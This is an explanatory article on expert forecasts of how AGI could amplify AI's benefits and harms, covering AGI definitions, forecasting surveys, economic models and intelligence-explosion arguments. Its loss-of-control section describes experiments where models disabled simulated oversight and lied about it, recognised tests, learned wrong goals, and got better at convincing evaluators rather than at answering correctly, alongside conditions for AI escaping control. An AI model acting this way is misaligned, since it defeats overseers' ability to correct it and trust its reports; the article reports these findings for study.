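# What experts expect AGI to do to society if it arrives this century: larger benefits, larger risks

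## Narrow AI, AGI and how experts are asked about its effects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would match or exceed skilled people across most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it. Researchers who think someone may succeed this century mostly expect AGI to enlarge the effects AI already has, both useful ones, such as faster research and better medicine, and harmful ones, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs. Nobody can check this by observation yet, because no existing system is generally accepted as AGI. The evidence consists of arguments and a growing number of surveys and forecasting studies. Experts' answers in those studies depend a good deal on what they took AGI to mean and how researchers asked the question.

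### What counts as AGI

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as reading medical scans or recommending videos. The chess program Stockfish, for example, beats every human player but can do nothing else. The large models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are general-purpose AI, because one system can write, translate, program and answer questions about law or medicine. People disagree about whether such models are already AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models at the time were, because generality is the key property of AGI.

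Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They argued that a definition also needs a standard of performance, because a system can be general enough to attempt everything and still be wrong too often. Their Google DeepMind framework classifies systems by whether they are narrow or general and by how well they perform compared with people: "Emerging" (about equal to an unskilled person), "Competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "Expert" (the 90th percentile), "Exceptional" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it may be superhuman at a few things and still rank low overall. They placed the ChatGPT of September 2023 at Emerging and left every higher general level empty.

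That placement is three years old, and the models have improved a great deal since. Morris and colleagues also conceded that placing systems unambiguously would require a standard benchmark, which did not exist. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), researchers at Google try to lay the groundwork for one, starting with a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Elsewhere the company has written of AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which drops both the autonomy and the economic test. Morris and colleagues like the charter's focus on what a system can do, but they object that some intelligent activity has no clear price, and that economic value seems to require deployment, which law or ethics might prevent even if a system is capable.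 They put OpenAI's threshold at Exceptional on their own scale, two levels above Competent, the level they think fits most other definitions.

A more exact test comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts, accurate forecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed in repeated waves since 2025. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets it out, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

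- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

These definitions can classify the same system differently. A system that did every desk job as well as the median person in that job, at ten times the cost, would be Competent AGI on the DeepMind grid but would fail LEAP's test on both skill and cost. It is unclear whether it would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because half the people in each job would still be better at it and much economically valuable work is physical. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a different standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

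Some definitions of AGI use economic results instead of capabilities. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10% a year. Such definitions are awkward for forecasting AGI's effects because they include the effects. Under the second, for example, it is pointless to ask whether AGI would speed up growth, since only a system that speeds up growth counts as AGI.

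### Two senses of amplification

"Amplification" here means the expectation that AGI would magnify what AI already does. It covers two rather different claims.

The more modest claim is that an existing effect gets larger, faster or wider. One such benefit is fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expected these deaths to fall by 2050 even if AI advances slowly, and expected about 1.1 million fewer a year if it advances fast. Hacking is one such harm. State-backed groups have already used AI to help with attacks, and METR expects that AGI could automate such operations on a large scale.

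The stronger claim is that an effect changes in kind if it grows large enough. Today AI helps scientists search the literature and clean their data, but the number of trained scientists still limits how much research gets done. If AI systems could run whole projects, that limit would largely disappear. As for harms, faulty software today does damage until somebody turns it off. A system that ran major corporate, military or government functions, and whose aims differed from its operators', might be able to stop people from turning it off. If it did, people could no longer stop the harm and repair it, which is why METR treats loss of control as a separate risk.

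The border between the two is blurry. METR notes that the dangers it lists could come from systems short of AGI "to lesser degrees". Surveys also measure the size of a change much better than its kind, since a death count or a growth rate can only go up or down. To identify changes in kind, researchers usually have to offer descriptions and ask which one fits. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) offered three for 2050: AI as a useful tool that leaves social structures unchanged, AI that transforms several sectors while most institutions cope, and AI that reshapes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

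### How researchers ask

Questions that ask experts to choose among descriptions like these are opinion questions. They are quick to answer and show roughly where people stand, but later events can't settle who was right because nobody has defined what would count as reshaping society.

In the kind of expert elicitation that matters most here, researchers ask for probabilities or estimates that people can later check. In the same study, Karger and colleagues ask for the growth rate of the US economy between the beginning of 2045 and the beginning of 2050, and name the official data series that will decide the answer. Respondents often give several percentiles for a quantity like this. The 50th percentile, or median, is the value that the respondent thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. Researchers then report the median of all the respondents' medians, which is what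 "the median expert expects 4%" refers to.

That single number doesn't show how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) that individual uncertainty and disagreement each account for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's central forecast was 18%, and the median 25th-percentile forecast was 9%, which amounts to a three-in-four chance that the share will be at least 9%.

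LEAP also pays for accuracy, using a proper scoring rule. The best-known such rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise the expected penalty to 0.30. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe, at least on questions that resolve while the panel is running. A forecast for 2050 can't be rewarded this way for decades. Murphy and colleagues hope to get around this by checking how people's accuracy on short-range questions relates to their long-range views.

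Knowing how AI works and being good at forecasting are different skills, so several studies also survey superforecasters, people with a proven record in past forecasting tournaments. Most of LEAP's superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, and the others did very well on a public forecasting site. Their record, mostly on geopolitical questions, is a reason to listen to them about AI, but it is weaker evidence that they can forecast events several decades away.

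In each round of a Delphi study, experts rate each item anonymously, see how the group answered and why, and may then revise their ratings. As IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains, anonymity limits the pressure to conform. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, who went through three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the researchers gave them histograms of the ratings, the written comments and summaries of those comments.

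For some questions, which used five-point scales, the researchers counted a result as consensus only if more than 60% of answers fell exactly on the median and at least 90% fell within one point of it. If the median was 4, more than six in ten experts had to choose 4 and at least nine in ten had to choose 3, 4 or 5. For severity, the researchers asked each expert to divide probability among five categories, so an expert who thought a risk was probably mild but possibly disastrous could record both beliefs. Experts may have revised their answers less because the later questionnaires came with their earlier answers filled in, and leaving them unchanged was easiest.

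### Three scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute mostly avoids relying on the term "AGI" in its studies because people define it differently. It describes three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030 and asks what would follow from each. The table summarizes the version that Karger and colleagues used.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student; breakthroughs still come from human-run labs | Autonomous labs with human assistants make rapid advances in solar cells or fusion parts, but no revolutions | Autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or even days |
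| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels fit for a mainstream publisher after normal editing | A prize-calibre novel, its film adaptation and the contracts for both |
| Office work | Well-defined tasks of an hour or less | Projects lasting several days, with suppliers and budgets | Running a publishing house or film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive |
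| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, unaided and as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing if it fails |

A capability counts only if some system can do the job about as reliably as suitable professionals, at a computing cost no higher than such a professional's 2025 salary for the same time. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents have to judge for themselves how widely it would be adopted. In the rapid scenario, AI could do every paralegal's work, but regulation, custom or the slow reorganisation of firms might keep paralegals employed for years.

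"Slow" is a somewhat misleading name, because robots that unload dishwashers and software that handles half of all day-long programming jobs would be a real advance on 2025. Some of this may be close. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on METR's software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Comparing the slow and rapid worlds therefore means comparing somewhat more AI with much more AI, and is little help in understanding a world in which progress stops.

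The rapid scenario comes close to most definitions of AGI. It is stricter than LEAP's own definition on cost, and it requires skilled robots, which the DeepMind and LEAP definitions do not. But it is looser in that respondents choose whichever scenario fits 2030 best, so they could choose "rapid" for a world that falls well short of its description. LEAP's experts do not seem to equate the rapid scenario with AGI. On average they gave the scenario 23% for 2030, while the median date for AGI in a later wave was 2050.

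Murphy and colleagues present the 23% as a chance, but they asked forecasters what share of panelists would pick each scenario in 2030. A forecaster who was sure how the technology would develop might still answer 50% for "rapid" if they expected 2030 to be a borderline case. Karger and colleagues instead asked how likely each scenario was to be the panel's most common choice, which is a probability. They also showed their respondents the earlier panel's averages first, which may have pulled the answers towards those averages.

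### Conditional forecasts, with an invented example

A conditional forecast is a prediction of one thing assuming another happens first. For example, a respondent in these studies may forecast life expectancy three times, once for each scenario. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, two forecasters agree on how likely each scenario is, and each predicts how many new medicines a country will approve in 2040.

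| Scenario | Probability (both) | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 60 | 80 |
| Moderate | 50% | 80 | 88 |
| Rapid | 20% | 150 | 100 |

An overall forecast is the sum of the predictions, each multiplied by the probability of its scenario. For A this gives 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.2 × 150 = 88, and for B it gives 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 88 + 0.2 × 100 = 88. A survey that asked only for the overall figure would miss their disagreement about how much fast AI progress matters for medicine. A predicts 90 more medicines if progress is rapid than if it is slow, while B predicts only 20 more.

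Now suppose that A comes to expect faster AI progress and changes the probabilities to 10%, 40% and 50%. A's overall forecast rises to 113, but the gap is still 90. The overall forecast depends on both how fast A thinks AI will advance and what A thinks AI would do, while the gap reflects only the latter. The gap is therefore the natural measure of amplification, although it need not be a causal effect, since a world with rapid AI progress may differ from one with slow progress in other ways.

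Harms work the same way. If A puts the chance of some disaster at 1% in the slow world, 2% in the moderate one and 4% in the rapid one (again, invented figures), the overall chance is 2.1%. The chance in the rapid world is three percentage points higher than in the slow one, or four times as high, and these two descriptions can give a reader very different impressions.

The arithmetic is exact for probabilities and averages but not, in general, for medians. Most of these studies collect medians, so a study's published forecasts for the three scenarios may not add up to its published overall forecast.

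## Why researchers expect AGI to enlarge AI's effects, and why some do not

Researchers have proposed about half a dozen mechanisms by which rapid AI progress could lead to very different outcomes from slow progress, and each starts from something AI already does. The broadest review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It covers general-purpose AI, mainly its risks. Its evidence ends before December 2025, so its statements about what AI cannot yet do have aged quickly.

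The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes four scenarios for AI in 2030. In the fastest, which is the closest to AGI, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can pursue broad goals on its own. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, including one in which progress stalls.

### Whole jobs instead of single tasks

Today AI mostly speeds up parts of jobs and leaves the rest to people. Bengio and colleagues report that it typically raises productivity by 15–30% in experiments in real workplaces. The effect on workers depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it takes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so employment in it tends to rise while pay falls. If it takes the beginners' tasks, pay tends to rise and employment to fall.

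AGI might leave people very little work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines take over tasks in order of complexity. In the model, wages can keep rising if automation is slow enough that there is always sufficient work for people, but they collapse if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do and machines reach it. New kinds of work appeared after earlier waves of automation, but an AGI could do the new work too. The expected benefits also come from machines doing people's work, because medical or legal expertise would become cheap for people who now go without it.

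To replace most workers, AGI would have to be cheaper than people in nearly every task, as well as able to do the work. If chips stayed scarce, firms would reserve AGI for the most valuable work and keep hiring people for the rest. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the disagreement among economists to this assumption about cost. Early data don't resolve the disagreement. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI use or exposure and overall employment, while others found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations.

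### Research with fewer human limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known hopeful case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He guesses that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that people would otherwise make in 50 to 100. A fairly small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of that progress, and he thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The tenfold figure is an informed guess that already allows for delays, since cell growth and clinical trials take time.

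AI research is a special case because AI systems can themselves do AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028.

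Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so both men work for companies that profit when people believe such forecasts. But according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the prominent academics Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao have also warned that AI able to replicate and improve itself could threaten humanity's existence. In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined Pachocki, Clark and others in a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

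Good treated the explosion as certain once the first such machine existed. It would not be certain if improvements became harder to find faster than the machines became better at finding them. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would limit even a very clever system.

### Expertise that companies can copy

A hospital that needs another expert radiologist has to find one or spend years training one, but a company with an AI system as good as an expert can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night. In a January 2026 essay, according to Quartz, Amodei pictured millions of systems smarter than Nobel laureates, working at machine speed and coordinating flawlessly.

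The effect of copying is easiest to see in computer security. In the final of a competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. If AI could do the rest reliably, the number of skilled hackers would no longer limit the number of attacks.

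Defenders can use the same systems to find flaws before attackers do and repair them, so it is unclear whether copying helps attackers or defenders more. The answer may depend less on AI than on other conditions, such as how quickly people install the repairs. Bengio and colleagues point out that hospitals, power companies and other critical services lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, which slows their adoption, while attackers can use whatever works.

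Copying an AI system also helps much less when the scarce resource is physical. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A novice would still need to get materials and do the laboratory work, and researchers have not established how much protection those obstacles give.

### Mistakes that people cannot reverse

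Many AI errors do little damage because someone sees the output before acting on it. This check sometimes fails, as when lawyers have filed briefs citing precedents that a chatbot invented. But an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, can mistakenly send a payment or delete a file before anyone notices. When several agents work together, one agent's mistake can also spread to the others.

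Some researchers worry that more capable agents could cause a worse problem, loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define this as AI operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They give three conditions for it. The system must be able to defeat attempts to control it, for example by hiding what it does and carrying out long plans. It must tend to use those abilities against people's intentions. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, such as a cloud computing platform where it could start new copies of itself.

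The harmful tendency can arise without anyone intending harm. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned the wrong goal, even though training had seemed to go well. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators but no better at giving correct answers.

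Laboratory experiments have also produced more troubling behaviour. Models that researchers told to pursue a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but they provide much less evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use, since instructions like "at all costs" invite it.

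Some experts think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Either would prevent the outcome, which requires all three conditions at once. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress and adequate safety work, has become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Of the three conditions, people control deployment most directly, but tight limits on an agent's access and permissions also make it less useful, so competing companies have a reason to relax them.

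### Governments and companies that need fewer people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, officials, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI gradually took over those roles, the dependence would weaken, and so might the incentive to treat people well. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have little to fear from a general strike, and one with an automated army would not need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. In their account, this could happen without any AI system rebelling, because competition pushes each organisation to replace people, and those that do so gain the money and influence to shape the rules for everyone else.

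Power could also concentrate much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if AI progress accelerated sharply, a company or government with a small technical lead could become far more powerful than any rival. In his January essay, also covered by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei warned of abuse by authoritarian states and within democracies, and called for laws to protect civil liberties and for great caution with autonomous weapons and surveillance. A small group could also train hidden objectives into a widely used model. Researchers have done this with simple objectives, but nobody has established that it would work in practice.

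However, people might keep their political power after losing their economic leverage, as pensioners in democracies do. Few pensioners work, yet governments are careful not to offend them. This is only partly reassuring, because today's pensioners live in countries that still need other people's labour, and there has never been a democracy that needed almost no labour. Whether people would keep their rights in one is more a question about politics than about AI, which makes Kulveit and colleagues' argument hard to test.

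### Less time for institutions to adapt

Governments already struggle to keep up with AI. Rules made before there is enough evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Faster progress makes it worse, because new systems appear while researchers are still studying the previous ones. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies within four years.

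Speed can also turn a manageable change into a damaging one. Workers can retire from an occupation that shrinks over thirty years, but they have to find another if it disappears in three. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the China Shock, a sudden rise in Chinese imports whose harm some economists attribute partly to its pace. They add that sudden jumps in ability would leave less time to put safeguards in place, so speed aggravates all the other mechanisms. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues for managing the pace of progress.

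AI's effects may arrive more slowly than its abilities, in which case institutions would not come under this pressure. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training. If most uses of AGI took that long or longer, institutions would have more time than the pace of new models suggests.

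### The case for a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, build on this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect AI to change a great deal. They expect the change to take decades, and they expect people to remain in control of it. (Both also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser.)

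Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method and changing how people work. A laboratory can release a new model in months, but developers then have to turn it into dependable products, and organisations have to adopt those products and rearrange their work around them. Electric motors brought factories limited gains at first because owners had to redesign buildings, production lines and jobs to use them well, which took about forty years. They expect adoption to be slowest where errors are most dangerous, because people in those fields have good reason to demand proof that the products are dependable.

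AI adoption looks fast or slow depending on the measure. Bengio and colleagues report that 46% of US workers were using general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% in December 2024, and that the technology has spread faster in the US than personal computers or the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an earlier finding that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a hospital, so the rapid uptake of chatbots is weak evidence of how soon institutions will reorganize around AI.

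Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI, with the help of audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs. They also doubt the classic story in which an AI ruins the world by taking an instruction too literally, because a system that misread instructions so badly would have failed at small jobs first, and nobody would have put it in charge of large ones. This is a good answer to worries about clumsy systems, but it works less well against a system that behaves properly whenever it recognises a test.

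They favour resilience, meaning that society should prepare to absorb harms it cannot predict. For example, they would rely more on email filters and other defences to stop AI-written scam emails than on models that refuse to write them. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few companies, since that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similarly modest view in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimates that AI can affect about 20% of tasks and that using it will be profitable within ten years for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. The average saving on them is about 14.4% of total cost, which implies that productivity would rise by about 0.66% over the decade,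 or less than 0.1% a year. He lowers the ten-year figure to 0.53% because the early studies covered tasks that AI learns easily.

The calculation is transparent, so readers can see where they disagree. If AI were profitable to use on half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give 25% over the decade, or about 2.3% a year. Acemoglu based his inputs on early-2020s AI tools and left out scientific discoveries that AI might assist. His result is a forecast for AI that improves modestly and is weak evidence about AGI, but it does show how much would have to change before AI transformed an economy.

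### Why automating 90% of tasks need not multiply output by ten

Suppose a firm employs 100 people, and everything it makes requires all of its tasks in fixed proportions. AI then takes over the tasks of 90 of them at no cost, while the other ten do work that AI cannot do. How much the firm can now produce depends on the displaced workers.

| The 90 displaced workers | Output compared with before |
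|---|---|
| Leave the firm, or cannot do the remaining tasks | The same |
| Move to the remaining tasks but are half as productive there | 5.5 times |
| Move and do as well as the original ten | 10 times |

In the first row, the firm saves 90 salaries but produces no more, because the ten people still limit its output. In the second, the 90 do the work of 45, so the firm has the equivalent of 55 people where it had ten. Even when all 90 are fully productive, output rises only tenfold.

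The tenfold gain also requires the automated tasks to take no human time. If a share *a* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the total gain is 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*), a formula known in computer science as Amdahl's law. Suppose 90% of the work is automated, but people still spend a tenth as long on it as before because they have to check the results. Then *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 10, and the gain is 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3.

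Waiting time limits progress in the same way. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and AI removes every delay except four years of clinical trials, the drug arrives two and a half times as fast, however capable the AI is. Medicine as a whole could still speed up by more than that if many researchers worked on different drugs at once. But a more capable AI would not necessarily produce results faster, because trials, permits and construction could become the new constraints.

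Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. When one task becomes nearly free, people often use more of it and less of the expensive ones, as when engineers run simulations instead of building prototypes. The formula also implies large effects once automation is nearly complete, because raising the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the ceiling from ten times to a hundred. The last few tasks therefore matter a great deal, and by most definitions AGI would do the cognitive ones. Physical work would then become the main limit, unless robots improved as well.

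### How each side answers the other

People who expect large effects mostly accept this arithmetic but argue that the bottlenecks would not last. Much of the work of adopting AI is cognitive, such as rewriting old software, retraining staff and preparing the evidence that regulators want, and AGI could help with all of it. Electric motors, by contrast, could not redesign the factories that installed them. A firm that adopted AGI faster would also put pressure on its competitors to follow.

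Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that cleverness can't replace much of what organisations learn by experience. Carmakers had to drive self-driving cars for millions of miles to discover how they fail, and a hospital can learn how a new system fits its routines only by using it. Some of the delays are also deliberate. A regulator that received a perfect application in an hour might still want two years of results from patients.

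The argument that adoption will be slow seems strongest for mass unemployment and for the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because both require thousands of organisations to replace people. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because one group of attackers is enough to cause harm, and for AI research, because the few companies that do it adopt their own tools at once. If AI began to speed up its own development at those companies, its abilities could grow very quickly before most of the economy had adopted the previous generation of models.

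### Whether AI research can already sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, tried to find out whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun, which they define as progress that speeds up even if companies add no researchers or computing power. AI progress has been fast for years, but companies have also been adding a lot of both.

In the loop they study, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each of these three links has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output that follows from a 1% change in its input. Acceleration sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than one.

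Their rough calibration takes two of the elasticities from existing data. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, meaning that a given level of ability takes a third as much computing power to reach, while research inputs have also roughly tripled. That makes the return to research about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and estimate that capability has an elasticity of about 6.5 to algorithmic efficiency. The condition then becomes:

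1 × 6.5 × (gain in research effort per index point) > 1

One more point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the required 15%.

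A tripling of algorithmic efficiency over a year would add about seven index points. At 9% a point, that would multiply research effort by about 1.9, but it has to triple to keep up the pace. Progress from this loop alone would therefore slow down. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would widen the gap.

But the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. With that figure and the same tripling of inputs, a year of better algorithms would add about 15 points and raise research effort about 3.7 times, which is enough to pass the threshold. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six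 months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold, each unit of input produces less progress and the threshold is higher.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. In one comparison they cite, the Anthropic model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite an older pilot study that asked how likely it was that six years of AI progress would happen in two within the next few years. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

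Even if the feedback loop crossed the threshold, it might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and even if the process needed no computing power, the total would still be 50. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Companies may also need more computing power to test and use better algorithms, and local opposition can block the data centres that supply it. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

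Other models include ways around such limits. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two sources of acceleration. Advances in one field of research can help other fields, such as chip design, and the extra output pays for more research. These links can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. (Basil Halperin is an author of both papers, so they are not independent checks on each other.)

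Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that the most extreme kind of growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It requires the time each generation of AI takes to produce the next to shrink rapidly towards zero, which cannot happen if each generation needs even a week of training. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which would be fast enough to overwhelm most institutions.

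The effects the wider world would notice depend on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to begin in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than in work where success is hard to define. AI could then solve old mathematical problems and help chemists find new materials while doing little for a school or a city government.

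## What authors of AI papers expect: the AI Impacts surveys

Several teams have asked AI researchers, who know the technology better than most people who argue about it, what they expect it to do. In a forerunner of the AI Impacts surveys, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist and how it would affect humanity in the long run. They defined HLMI as a system that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

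AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, uses the same term in its surveys but defines it much more strictly. It considers HLMI achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to exclude tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would adopt them. This definition is also stricter than LEAP's definition of AGI, because it includes physical work and leaves no task at which people are still better.

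AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with almost the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 round, which was the largest. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results only in September 2026, when the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported them in some detail, so even the newest answers are nearly two years old.

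### How AI Impacts found its respondents

In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at five major AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people they reached, 2,778 (15%) replied.

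AI Impacts offered respondents $50, because a small trial had shown that payment brought in substantially more replies. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". If it had mentioned extinction, people worried about it might have been more likely to answer, and the results would have exaggerated how common the worry is.

Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, so that Grace and colleagues could cover more topics without making the survey too long. About 2,700 people answered the question on HLMI's long-run effect, for example, and 1,345 rated specific harms. Some critics took the smaller numbers to mean that most people had skipped the questions about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies that people who saw an ordinary question answered it 96% of the time on average.

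For the December 2024 round, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. The researchers removed nearly a quarter of these because they came from people invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents for analysis. The number removed suggests that the mailing list was not very accurate.

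### HLMI's long-run effect, from extremely good to extremely bad

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among its possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from extremely good to extremely bad, and the survey gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad effect.

In the 2023 survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. Nearly half of the optimists (48.4%) put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at least that high, and 58.6% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good outcomes.

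64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. This is probably the best support in the series for the view that AGI would enlarge both benefits and harms, because it shows that most individual researchers hold both expectations at once. An average could have looked the same if some researchers had expected only an extremely good outcome and the rest only an extremely bad one.

However, the question doesn't measure how much larger the effects would be. AI Impacts did not ask the same people to rate a future without HLMI, so readers cannot calculate a difference as they can between the slow and rapid scenarios. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "extremely good" meant.

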